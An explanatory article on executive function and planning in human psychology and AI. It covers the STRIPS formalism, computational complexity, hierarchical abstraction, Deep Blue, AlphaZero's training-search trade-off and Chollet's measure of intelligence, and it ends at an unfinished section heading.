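# Executive function and planning in software: what would count as a conceptual advance toward artificial general intelligence

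## What executive function and planning mean in people and in programs

Executive function is the set of abilities that direct thought and action toward a goal. It covers setting a goal and keeping to it, planning, holding back wrong responses, switching when a rule or an approach stops working, resolving competing demands, and working memory. Planning is the narrower ability to find a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. A cook who gets four dishes to the table at eight o'clock uses all of these abilities, and so does a programmer who tracks down a bug in a large piece of software. AI researchers have adopted both terms because programs now work on jobs with hundreds of steps, and a program that answers single questions well may still fail at such a job.

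Much of the interest comes from the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the range of their cognitive abilities. Definitions differ. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use human cognitive capabilities as the reference point and sort them into ten faculties, including executive functions. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage, but they acknowledge that the empirical work to support this remains to be done.

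### Where the idea came from

Neurologists saw that patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, could keep their knowledge and separate skills but lose the ability to manage them in daily life. The best known is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) recounts that such patients have severe trouble regulating their behaviour, yet some of them do remarkably well on IQ tests. The link to one brain region is loose, however, because some people with frontal damage pass the usual tests of control and some with damage elsewhere fail them. "Executive" is therefore best read as the name of a function rather than a place in the brain.

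Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed a mechanism for that management. On their account, people do most things automatically. Each practised action has a stored pattern, called a schema. What a person sees and the activity of other schemas raise or lower the schema's activation, and the schema controls the action once its activation passes a threshold. When several schemas compete, a routine process called contention scheduling selects among them. A second level, the supervisory attentional system, can only bias this competition, by adding activation to some schemas and suppressing others.

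They name five kinds of situation in which people need the second level:

- planning or deciding
- trouble-shooting, when an action already under way goes wrong
- new or badly learned sequences of actions
- danger or technical difficulty
- a strong habit or a temptation that has to be overcome

Everyday slips show what happens without supervision. Norman and Shallice repeat William James's story of a person who went to the bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed. Taking off one's clothes in a bedroom belongs to both routines, and the person followed the more frequent one. Supervision is slow, though, and handles one thing at a time, while habit can handle several. Much of the support for the theory came from introspection, as Norman and Shallice openly say, but the distinction between low-effort routine and effortful supervision has lasted, and it also appears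 in software.

Shallice went on to design a test, the Tower of London (1982), in which a person rearranges coloured beads on three pegs of unequal height to match a picture in as few moves as possible. It is a variant of the older Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes. Psychologists adopted both as tests of planning, though it is less clear whether they measure it.

### One ability or several

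Miyake and colleagues tested whether executive function is a single ability, in which case one good test would be enough to measure it in a person or a program. No test measures control alone. In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a printed colour word and ignores the word, so the score depends on colour vision and reading as well as on restraint. The researchers therefore gave 137 students several tests for each of three functions and used statistics to extract what the tests of each function had in common. The functions were inhibition (tested by the Stroop task, for example), shifting (alternately adding 3 to and subtracting 3 from a list of numbers) and updating (keeping in mind the last four letters of a running series).

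The correlations between the three functions were between .42 and .63. Models that treated the functions as a single ability (correlations of 1) or as unrelated abilities (correlations of 0) fitted the data significantly worse than a model with three distinct but related functions. The estimates are rough because the study had only 137 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition runs from .30 to .96.

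Later work supports this picture but doesn't settle it. *Miyake Revisited* (Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues, 2026) tested 247 young adults on nine such tasks and again found that a model with three correlated functions fitted best, though by some measures the fit was poor. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Karr and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 46 samples with 9,756 people and found that the favoured model changed with age; for preschool children, one or two factors were enough. Inhibition is the most disputed of the three functions. Several studies could not distinguish it from whatever all the tasks share. One interpretation, which Demeyer and colleagues report, is that the shared part is the ability to keep a goal active.

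Miyake and colleagues left planning off their list because it was broader than the other three functions and harder to define precisely. They did give their students the Tower of Hanoi, and of the three functions, only inhibition predicted performance. Most people, left to their own method, choose whichever move makes the disks look more like the target. But 33% of the moves in the best solution look like steps backward, because they put a disk on a peg that must later be free. People made 68% of their first errors at one of these moves. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the puzzle, as psychologists usually give it, should not count as a planning test.

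Applying any of this to software also requires care, because researchers identified the three functions from differences among people, who have similarly organized brains and all develop through childhood. Programs differ from one another for other reasons, so their strengths and weaknesses may not cluster in the same way.

### Six components, at dinner and at work

Burnell and colleagues list six executive functions. The table illustrates each with one example from a person cooking dinner and one from a program that has to repair a fault in a company's billing software.

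| Component | Meaning | Cooking for guests | Repairing billing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting and maintenance | Choosing a goal and keeping it in force | One guest cannot eat nuts, and the cook still acts on this three hours later | The order to leave customer records alone still governs the hundredth action |
| Planning | Finding a sequence of actions that leads to the goal | Dessert comes first, because it has to cool | Reproduce the fault, locate it, edit the code, run the tests |
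| Inhibitory control | Holding back a habitual response when the goal calls for another | Not salting the pot, since the stock is already salty | Not applying the usual repair when this fault only resembles the usual one |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule, task or approach | The oven dies, and the roast becomes a stew | The suspected file is sound, so the search moves elsewhere |
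| Conflict resolution | Settling contradictory information, goals or responses | The recipe says done, the thermometer says raw | The manual and the code disagree about the tax rate |
| Working memory | Holding information and operating on it for a goal | Scaling a recipe from four to six while adding ingredients | Carrying a changed name correctly through five files |

The boundaries of executive function are partly a matter of convention. Burnell and colleagues classify noticing and correcting errors as metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking, but note that other researchers count such control as executive. Burnell and colleagues also list planning beside the other five, whereas *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) puts it in a top layer of abilities that coordinate simpler ones such as memory and attention. The second arrangement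 makes it easier to see why a program's failure at a task that needs a plan is hard to diagnose. The program may have planned badly, or it may have lost a fact halfway through.

The DeepMind list describes what a system can do, not how it does it. A program that keeps to its goal because an engineer wrote code to repeat the instruction every minute passes the same test as one that keeps to it in some more general way. Engineers also use several of the psychologists' words differently. "Attention" in a language model is a calculation that weights some parts of a text more heavily than others, and "memory" may be a file on a disk. Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers by the ability under study and had to write special rules to avoid being misled by such words.

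The psychological terms are useful here. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) applies three of them (working memory, inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility) to language models and reports weaknesses in each. For example, earlier information interferes with retrieving a newer update much more than it does in people. Many of the studies it surveys date from 2024 or earlier, so it is a better guide to which failures can occur than to how often they occur today.

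### An exact definition of planning

Planning is the only one of the six that computer scientists have defined precisely. A state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it adds to or deletes from the list. A planning problem consists of a set of actions, a start state and a goal, which is a list of facts that should hold at the end.

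In symbols, an action $a$ is possible in state $s$ if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state containing every goal fact. Each action must be possible at its point in the sequence.

Three blocks, A, B and C, start with C on A, and with A and B on the table. The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and its top must be clear. It can go on the table, which always has room, or on another block whose top is clear.

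1. Move C from A to the table. C's top is clear, so the move is possible. It deletes "C is on A" and adds "C is on the table" and "A is clear".
2. Move B from the table onto C. Both are clear. The move adds "B is on C" and deletes "C is clear".
3. Move A from the table onto B. Both are clear, and the move adds "A is on B".

Both goal facts now hold, so the sequence is a plan, and no shorter plan exists. Anyone can check the plan line by line without knowing how its author found it.

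The first move achieves neither goal fact. A more tempting one is to put B onto C, which achieves half the goal immediately. But that leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three, so B and then C have to come off, and the whole job takes five moves. Starting with the other half of the goal does no better. If C goes to the table and A goes onto B, B can't move onto C until A comes off. Computer scientists call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose work in the 1970s made it well known. The students had the same difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi, where a good move can look like no progress or even a step backward. The anomaly shows that planning and inhibitory control overlap even in a toy problem.

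The definition assumes that someone has supplied the goal, the list of actions and their exact effects, that the program can see the whole state, and that nothing changes unless the program acts. Few jobs meet all these conditions. For example, a person asked to "sort out the billing problem" must first work out what would count as solving it.

### Making a plan is only part of it

Suppose a robot arm starts to carry out the three-block plan, but during the first step C slips and lands on B. The plan is still a correct answer to the original problem, but the arm can no longer follow it, because step 2 requires B to be clear.

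What happens next depends on abilities that are not part of the plan. The system has to observe the actual state and compare it with the expected one. Without that comparison, the arm will reach for B as originally planned. The system then has to decide whether to repeat the step, repair the plan or make a new one from the present position. Here the repair is easy, because the arm only has to put C on the table and continue.

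So a system can fail by making a bad plan, executing a good one badly, overlooking a failure, or noticing the failure and persisting anyway. These faults need different remedies, but a score that records only whether the job got done doesn't distinguish them. Such a score can also overstate how well a program plans, because a program that tries moves at random until a checker accepts the result may finish the three-block job without a plan.

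### How earlier programs handled control

The first programs of this sort handled goals explicitly. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s around a method they called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If that action is not yet possible, the program sets a subgoal of making it possible and applies the same method to that subgoal. In the blocks example, A is not on B, and moving A would remove that difference. But A is not clear, so the program's first subgoal is to clear it.

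Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS in 1971 as a planner for a mobile robot called Shakey. It combined means-ends analysis with a format that planners still use, which describes each action by its preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes. Because STRIPS worked on goals one after another, it could solve the three-block puzzle only with a longer plan that undid some of its own work. Planners of the mid-1970s, including Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, fixed this by interleaving steps toward different goals. This is a small, clear example of a conceptual advance, because a faster computer running STRIPS would have produced the same clumsy plan sooner.

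Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed from the early 1980s, deliberates only when its stored rules don't settle what to do next. When the rules give no answer, or several, Soar has reached an impasse, and it sets up a subgoal to resolve it. It then stores the result as a new rule, so that the same situation causes no impasse next time. As in Norman and Shallice's model, selection is routine most of the time, and a slower process takes over when routine fails.

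All three had a general method of control but lacked knowledge, so people had to write down the actions, rules and facts for each new subject by hand. This takes ten minutes for a world of three blocks, but many years for a company's billing department.

### Language models and what surrounds them

A language model, the kind of system at the centre of today's debate, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a text and gives a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit an enormous body of writing. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The trained model contains a vast store of knowledge that nobody had to write out as rules, but its basic design has no separate place for a goal and no list of actions with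 preconditions. If it keeps track of goals, actions or preconditions, it does so in the text it is working on or in its internal numbers, where finding them takes special experiments.

A reasoning model is a language model with further training by reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the kind of text that led to good scores more probable. The trained model writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. For the blocks problem, this reasoning might include a move of B onto C, a statement that A is now buried, and a return to the earlier position. This looks like search, but the written steps may or may not be what produces the answer.

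A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. For the robot arm, the harness would send the model a description of the blocks, pass its chosen move to the arm, take a photograph and report the result. It could also repeat the goal in every message, reject any move whose preconditions fail, and start over after a mistake. Each of these is a piece of executive function that an engineer, not the model, supplied.

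Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness around the model, because developers often keep the inner workings secret, the parts may not be separable, and people will use the whole system. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on what surrounds it, as if having a calculator made a person more intelligent. Their recommendation seems right for deciding whether a product is fit for a job, but it is awkward for tracing where an ability came from, because it combines the parts that one needs to tell apart.

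Finally, compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers can use more of it during training, on a larger model and more data, or when the model runs, on longer reasoning and more attempts. Faster chips and bigger data centres make more compute available for both.

Suppose a new system completes sixty out of a hundred long tasks, while its predecessor completed forty. The developer may have trained a larger model. Or the model may be the same, but it gets five attempts at each task instead of one, or the harness now saves the goal to a file and rereads it every few minutes. The improvement may also come from a conceptual advance, which here means a new method or organisation, comparable to interleaving the steps, that makes goal-directed behaviour more general.

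The categories will sometimes overlap. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning was both a new way to train language models and a new way to use enormous amounts of compute. A harness that saves its goal to a file is a new way of organising a system, but if it helps only with billing software, it hasn't made the system more general. The jump in score from forty to sixty looks the same in each case, so other evidence has to show whether the gain came from a new idea or from more of what already existed.

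## Theory: why planning is costly and what faster computers buy

How much a faster computer helps with planning depends on how quickly the work grows as plans get longer. The simplest method is blind search, in which a program tries every sequence of actions until one of them reaches the goal. With $b$ choices at each step and a plan of $d$ steps, the number of sequences is $b^d$. Three choices and twelve steps give

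$$3^{12} = 531{,}441$$

A computer that tests a million sequences a second needs about half a second for this. Every further step triples the work.

A computer a thousand times faster could test 531 million sequences in that half-second, enough for every plan of eighteen steps (387 million) but not nineteen (1.16 billion). The thousandfold gain in speed therefore adds about six steps. With $b$ choices at each step, it adds $\log 1000 / \log b$ steps, which is 6.3 for three choices and only 3 for ten. If computers double in speed every two years, gaining those six steps takes about twenty years.

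A small change to a task can cancel out such a gain. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a grid of rooms that can reach a red ball in 4 actions. If the agent must also keep the green door locked and satisfy two further conditions, the shortest plan takes 14 actions. With three choices at each step, the ten extra actions make a blind search 59,049 times larger.

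A program can do better than this by remembering which states it has already reached, because many sequences lead to the same state. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so the puzzle from the previous section is trivial for any computer. But ten blocks have about 59 million, and the number continues to grow rapidly as blocks are added.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), the British mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on this growth, known as the combinatorial explosion. The Science Research Council, which funded academic research in Britain, had asked him for an outsider's assessment. Programs that did well in toy worlds with a few objects failed in larger ones because the number of combinations grew much faster than computing power. He argued that the programs that did succeed relied on knowledge of one particular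 subject that people had built into them. British support for the field shrank afterwards.

Lighthill was right about blind search. Whether his argument also covers cleverer methods is a harder question, and he had no proof either way.

### What Bylander proved

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that for planning as the previous section defined it, just deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A problem in the class is complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class.

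The first half of Bylander's two-part proof shows that planning belongs to PSPACE. With $n$ facts, each true or false, there are $2^n$ possible states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than $2^n$ steps. With twenty facts, that can still be over a million steps, but a program can test whether such a plan exists without writing it down. It takes each state in turn as a possible halfway point and checks whether one half-length plan leads there and another leads on to the goal. It checks each half in the same way. The program stores only one halfway point at a time for each level of halving, so it needs little memory, though it takes a huge amount of time.

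Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by representing the operation of any computer with limited memory as a planning problem. The facts in the planning problem record the symbol in each memory cell, where the computer is reading, and what it is about to do. Three actions reproduce each step the computer takes. A plan exists exactly when the computer would finish and accept its input. So a program that could quickly decide whether a plan exists for every planning problem could also quickly solve any problem such a computer can solve.

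Simplifying the actions hardly helps, because the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact difficulty is still unknown for actions with one precondition and one effect. Bylander's result applies to any planner, whether it is STRIPS, a language model or a person.

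The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is a poor argument against AGI. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every planning problem quickly. If they are right, people don't have such a method either, and a machine could match people without one. Bylander observed that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. People must plan well by exploiting features of the problems they actually meet.

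Many problems have such features. To rearrange any number of blocks, a program can put them all on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which never takes more than two moves per block. But finding the shortest possible plan is still hard. Bylander found three kinds of restriction that guarantee an efficient solution method, but each seemed to need its own. Means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver, seemed sufficient only when actions have no preconditions. Bylander also cited his own work, in which most planning problems could be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they arise. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner similarly found that a simple blind search is provably fast in many benchmark domains if the goal is a single fact.

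So hardware alone can't make a planner efficient on every problem if, as is widely believed, PSPACE is larger than P. On ordinary problems, a planner's efficiency depends on whether it finds and uses their structure.

### What subgoals save

Subgoals are the most familiar kind of structure. Suppose someone gives the planner two correct intermediate states for the twelve-step problem, one after four steps and one after eight. With the final goal, that makes three subgoals of four steps each. The planner now runs three searches of $3^4 = 81$ sequences, or 243 in all. This cuts the work by a factor of 2,187, more than twice what the thousandfold faster computer achieved. The advantage also grows with the length of the plan:

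| Steps in the plan | Sequences in a blind search | Time at a million a second | Sequences with a correct subgoal every four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 531,441 | half a second | 243 |
| 16 | 43 million | 43 seconds | 324 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes | 405 |
| 24 | 282 billion | 3.3 days | 486 |
| 28 | 22.9 trillion | 265 days | 567 |

Richard Korf worked out the general case in *Planning as Search* (1987). He identified the distance between successive subgoals as a basic measure of a problem's difficulty. If no gap is longer than four steps, the exponent that matters is four, however long the whole plan is. He also analysed abstraction, in which a planner first solves a version of the problem that leaves out details, then uses each step of that rough plan as a subgoal for the detailed plan.

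Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, set out conditions under which this works, and Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, restate the derivation. Take a plan of $n$ steps. The planner first finds a rough plan of $\sqrt{n}$ steps, and then fills each of the $\sqrt{n}$ gaps with $\sqrt{n}$ detailed steps. The cost falls from $b^n$ to

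$$(\sqrt{n} + 1)\, b^{\sqrt{n}}$$

For sixteen steps and three choices, this is $5 \times 81 = 405$ instead of 43 million. The difference from the table's 324 is the cost of finding the rough plan, which the table leaves out. With more levels, where each step of one plan becomes $k$ steps in the next, the cost is

$$\frac{n-1}{k-1}\, b^k$$

With $k = 2$, the sixteen-step plan needs 15 searches of 9 sequences each, or 135 sequences in total. Since $b^k$ is now constant, doubling the length of the plan only about doubles the number of sequences to check.

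The Tower of Hanoi meets Knoblock's conditions. The planner considers only the largest disk at first, then adds the next largest at each level. This also avoids the moves that misled the students in Miyake's study. When Montgomery and Durfee tested the puzzle, abstraction reduced the growth in planning time from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. When they simulated a separate computer for each subproblem, the time grew only logarithmically. More hardware can therefore be very effective, but here it was effective because abstraction had already divided the problem into subproblems.

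### When subgoals interfere

The conditions are demanding. The subproblems must be equal in size, the number of levels must grow with the problem, and the final plan must not be much longer than necessary. Most importantly, the planner must never have to revise its solution to one subproblem because of another.

If two of the three subgoals in the twelve-step example interfere, the planner has to solve them together as one eight-step problem, and the count rises from 243 to $3^8 + 3^4 = 6{,}642$. If all three interfere, it returns to 531,441.

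The Sussman anomaly, the three-block puzzle from the previous section, is the smallest well-known case. Neither half of its goal works as a first subgoal. A better list of subgoals is C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Each takes one move, and none has to be undone. But "C on the table" isn't part of the goal, so the planner can't get this list just by splitting the goal into its parts.

In other problems, undoing earlier work seems unavoidable. Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving the 2×2×2 version of Rubik's Cube breaks up subgoals already achieved. His remedy was a program that searches for macro-operators, useful sequences of moves that it stores and later applies as single moves. Interference also affects language models. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro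 problems with many blocks. When two goal blocks shared each tower, its share of shortest plans fell from 21% to 10%, though it solved about as many problems as before.

A bad abstraction can be worse than none. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a family of problems with $n$ facts and compared two abstractions of each. Both take up the facts in pairs, and they differ only in which fact of each pair comes first. The planner finds a plan of $n$ steps with one order and a plan of $2^{n/2+1} - 2$ steps with the other. For twenty facts, that is 20 steps compared with 2,046. A planner of the time that used a standard rule of thumb and no abstraction could solve the same problems efficiently.

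Backstrom and Jonsson constructed these problems to make abstraction fail, so we can't infer from them how often it fails in practice. Still, the two researchers thought few real applications, if any, would meet the ideal conditions for the full saving.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined around 200 million positions a second, and its win became the standard example of a victory for sheer speed. Even at that speed, it would have needed more than 500 years to examine every possible sequence of twelve moves, six by each side. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so there are $35^{12}$ such sequences, or about 3.4 billion billion.

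Deep Blue avoided most of that work, without losing any accuracy, by using a much older method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program is considering a queen move and finds that one reply wins the queen. It doesn't need to look at the other replies, because the move is already bad. If the program always looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts the count to about $2 \times 35^6$, or 3.7 billion, which would take Deep Blue eighteen seconds. That reduces the work by a factor of about 900 million. Real programs don't order their moves perfectly, so they save less.

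Speed and chess knowledge also mattered. Deep Blue's engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote an elaborate formula for judging positions and supplied a library of openings. They also designed the chips specifically for chess. As a result, the machine could do nothing else. Playing draughts would have required different rules, a different formula and probably different chips. This fits Lighthill's complaint rather well, because people had supplied the knowledge that the computer used in its search.

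### How AlphaZero turns training into better search

However, extra compute can go into training instead of a longer search if the computer learns to judge positions for itself rather than relying on a formula that people wrote. Training can produce a better heuristic, which is an estimate of how promising a state is, and a better heuristic makes the search smaller. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton argues more broadly that methods of this sort, which improve as compute grows, eventually beat those built on human knowledge.

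AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest example. People gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no strategy, and it learned each game by playing against itself. At its centre is a neural network, which takes in a position and produces two things:

- the policy, a probability for each possible move, which is high for moves that look worth considering
- the value, an estimate of how the game will turn out from this position

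AlphaZero combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of play until it reaches a position that it hasn't yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move on the way there. Then it starts again from the top. At each position $s$ along the way, it takes the move $a$ with the highest score

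$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the move's average value so far, and $P$ is the policy's probability for the move. $N(s)$ is the number of times the program has chosen a move at this position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it chose this one, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term.

For example, suppose the program has chosen 16 times among three moves, and $c$ is 1:

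| Move | Times chosen | Average value | Policy probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.68 |
| Y | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.70 |
| Z | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.30 |

AlphaZero tries Y next. X has a better average, but the program has already examined it at length, and Y might still turn out to be better. Z gets little attention because the policy gives it a low probability and its one attempt so far went badly. When the search ends, AlphaZero normally plays the move it tried most often.

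The policy reduces $b$ in $b^d$, and the value reduces $d$ by letting the program stop and estimate the outcome without playing the game to its end. If the policy leaves only three moves worth considering at each turn, looking twelve moves ahead in chess involves 531,441 sequences, as in the first example, instead of 3.4 billion billion. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 60 million.

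The network improves by learning from the search, which usually finds better moves than the policy suggests on its own. Training adjusts the policy toward the moves the search favored and the value toward the actual results of the games, so the next search starts from better estimates. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, describes how this loop takes a network from random play to superhuman play with no further human input.

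### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones measured how compute affects the playing strength of such a system. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board. The first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are simple and the board can be any size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated them by playing them against each other and against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

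On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute made up for cutting search compute by a factor of about fifteen. A player that examines 512 positions before each move would need to examine only about 34 to play equally well if it had ten times the training, and only two or three if it had a hundred times. Once the search is down to a single position, more training cannot reduce it further.

Jones hadn't expected training to substitute so well for search, because he thought search needed much less compute. He reasoned that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Training is also done only once, while search is repeated at every move. Heavy training is therefore worthwhile for a player that will play many similar games, while a one-off job unlike anything in the training favours search.

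The results on board size bear more directly on the combinatorial explosion. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds seventeen cells. Each can be empty, black or white, so the number of ways to fill the board grows by a factor of $3^{17}$, about 129 million, though many of these could never occur in a game. The compute needed for perfect play grew only sevenfold with each increase in board size, so the trained systems had clearly learned a great deal about the game's structure.

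But sevenfold growth per step is still exponential. From 3×3 to 9×9, the increase is a factor of 117,649, and a thousandfold increase in compute adds between three and four board sizes. This is much better than enumerating positions, but as in blind search, each further step requires multiplying the compute again. This may be unavoidable, because Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is also PSPACE-complete.

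Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had learned something important, but found that strength rose smoothly with compute. A player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two games in three. He warned that this might be specific to Hex, but Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports. In these games, someone had to invent the combination of learning and search, and after that more compute made it predictably stronger.

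All of these games are unusually convenient for learning. The rules are fixed, the whole board is visible, a computer can play millions of games at almost no cost, and every game ends with a clear result. Work in a company's billing department has none of these features. AlphaZero also trained a separate network for each game, and Jones did so for each board size, so only the method carried over, not the skill. Researchers have since tested how much search contributes by weakening or removing it in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor.

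### Who supplies the subgoals and the goal

The worked example supplied correct subgoals without explaining how to find them, which may be the hard part. But even guesses that are usually wrong can help. If only one set of subgoals in ten is right, the planner needs to try about 2,430 sequences on average instead of 531,441, provided that it notices when a set has failed and tries another. This makes language models interesting for planning even if they can't plan reliably by themselves. Because they are trained on human writing, they can immediately suggest, for example, that a cook should make the dessert first. How well they do against classical planners is an empirical question.

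Programs can also construct abstractions. Knoblock (1994) described one called Alpine, which uses the definitions of the actions to choose which facts to ignore at first and in what order to bring them back. It reduced search significantly in his experiments. But Backstrom and Jonsson showed that Alpine can't distinguish the good order from the bad one in their problems, and that always choosing an order that permits the shortest plan is itself intractable. Alpine also starts from a list of facts written by a person. If the billing fault depends on a tax rule missing from that list, reordering the facts won't reveal the rule.

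Every result in this section assumes that the goal is already specified. Bylander's problems include a list of goal facts, and Hex has a rule for who has won. A search algorithm uses the goal to determine when to stop, and AlphaZero also needs it to learn, because it trains its value estimate on the results of its games. A request such as "sort out the billing problem" doesn't define success this precisely. If engineers choose a score that only roughly matches what the company wants, a faster computer will improve the score but may not bring the company closer to what it wants.

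Nothing in the mathematics rules out a system learning all of this from experience. With enough varied training, it might learn to find useful subgoals in unfamiliar jobs and to work out what people want from a vague request, much as AlphaZero learned to judge positions. In that case, more compute would have helped to produce general planning. Jones could predict how much compute a larger Hex board would need because he knew exactly how one board differs from the next, but nobody has a comparable measure of how Hex differs from the work of a billing department.

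## Proposed standards for recognising an advance

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by François Chollet (2019), includes in its definition of intelligence a measure of how far a new task lies from familiar ones. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted a standard that developers couldn't meet just by spending more on training. Other researchers have since proposed scoring AI systems on a broad range of human abilities. The proposals treat executive function very differently, and none directly tests for a conceptual advance.

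### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet uses chess as a warning that a program can match human skill at a task without the general abilities that people need for it. In 1973 Allen Newell, who helped build the General Problem Solver, listed the abilities that psychologists had found in chess players, including planning and means-ends analysis. Researchers assumed that a program would need the same abilities to play well. Deep Blue instead won by searching millions of positions a second, and what its engineers had learned carried over only to similar board games.

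Chollet identifies two shortcuts. Engineers can build their own knowledge of a task into the program, or they can train it on so much data that few situations are new to it. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good action for each, and always copy the action from the most similar stored situation. With enough data it would master the game but be no better at anything else. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

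Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given three things:

- priors, the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts on a task
- experience, the relevant information that it receives while practising
- generalisation difficulty, the degree to which the test goes beyond what the practice covered

Without its weights and averages, his formula for a system that has reached a given level of skill is

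$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

A system that solves 80% of a new kind of puzzle after ten practice puzzles rates higher than one that needs ten million to do the same. But if an engineer had built the trick behind the puzzles into the first system, its priors would be larger and its rating lower. Chollet bases all three quantities on the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. There is no general procedure for finding that length, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems.

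Testing by this definition requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Chollet also wants test designers to state what knowledge each test assumes. He would allow only knowledge that people probably have from birth, such as that objects persist and agents pursue goals, and a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. He built a set of visual puzzles called ARC on these principles, and its successors include games in which the player has to discover the goal.

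Chollet's scheme has no separate category for executive function. He thinks AI researchers should use psychologists' lists of abilities as inspiration at most, because psychologists still dispute the lists and they may apply only to people. Planning counts to the extent that it helps a system learn new tasks efficiently. A system that loses track of its goal in a long job could therefore score highly on a test of short puzzles.

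*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, suggests more generally that efficient learning, though clearly a sign of intelligence, may not be all there is to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he insists on human tasks as the frame of reference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead equates progress with a rise in a system's expected performance over all computable tasks, or over some other very broad set. That score is hypothetical, and if it covered all computable tasks, it would include performance on countless tasks that no person would ever want done.

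### Ten abilities and one score

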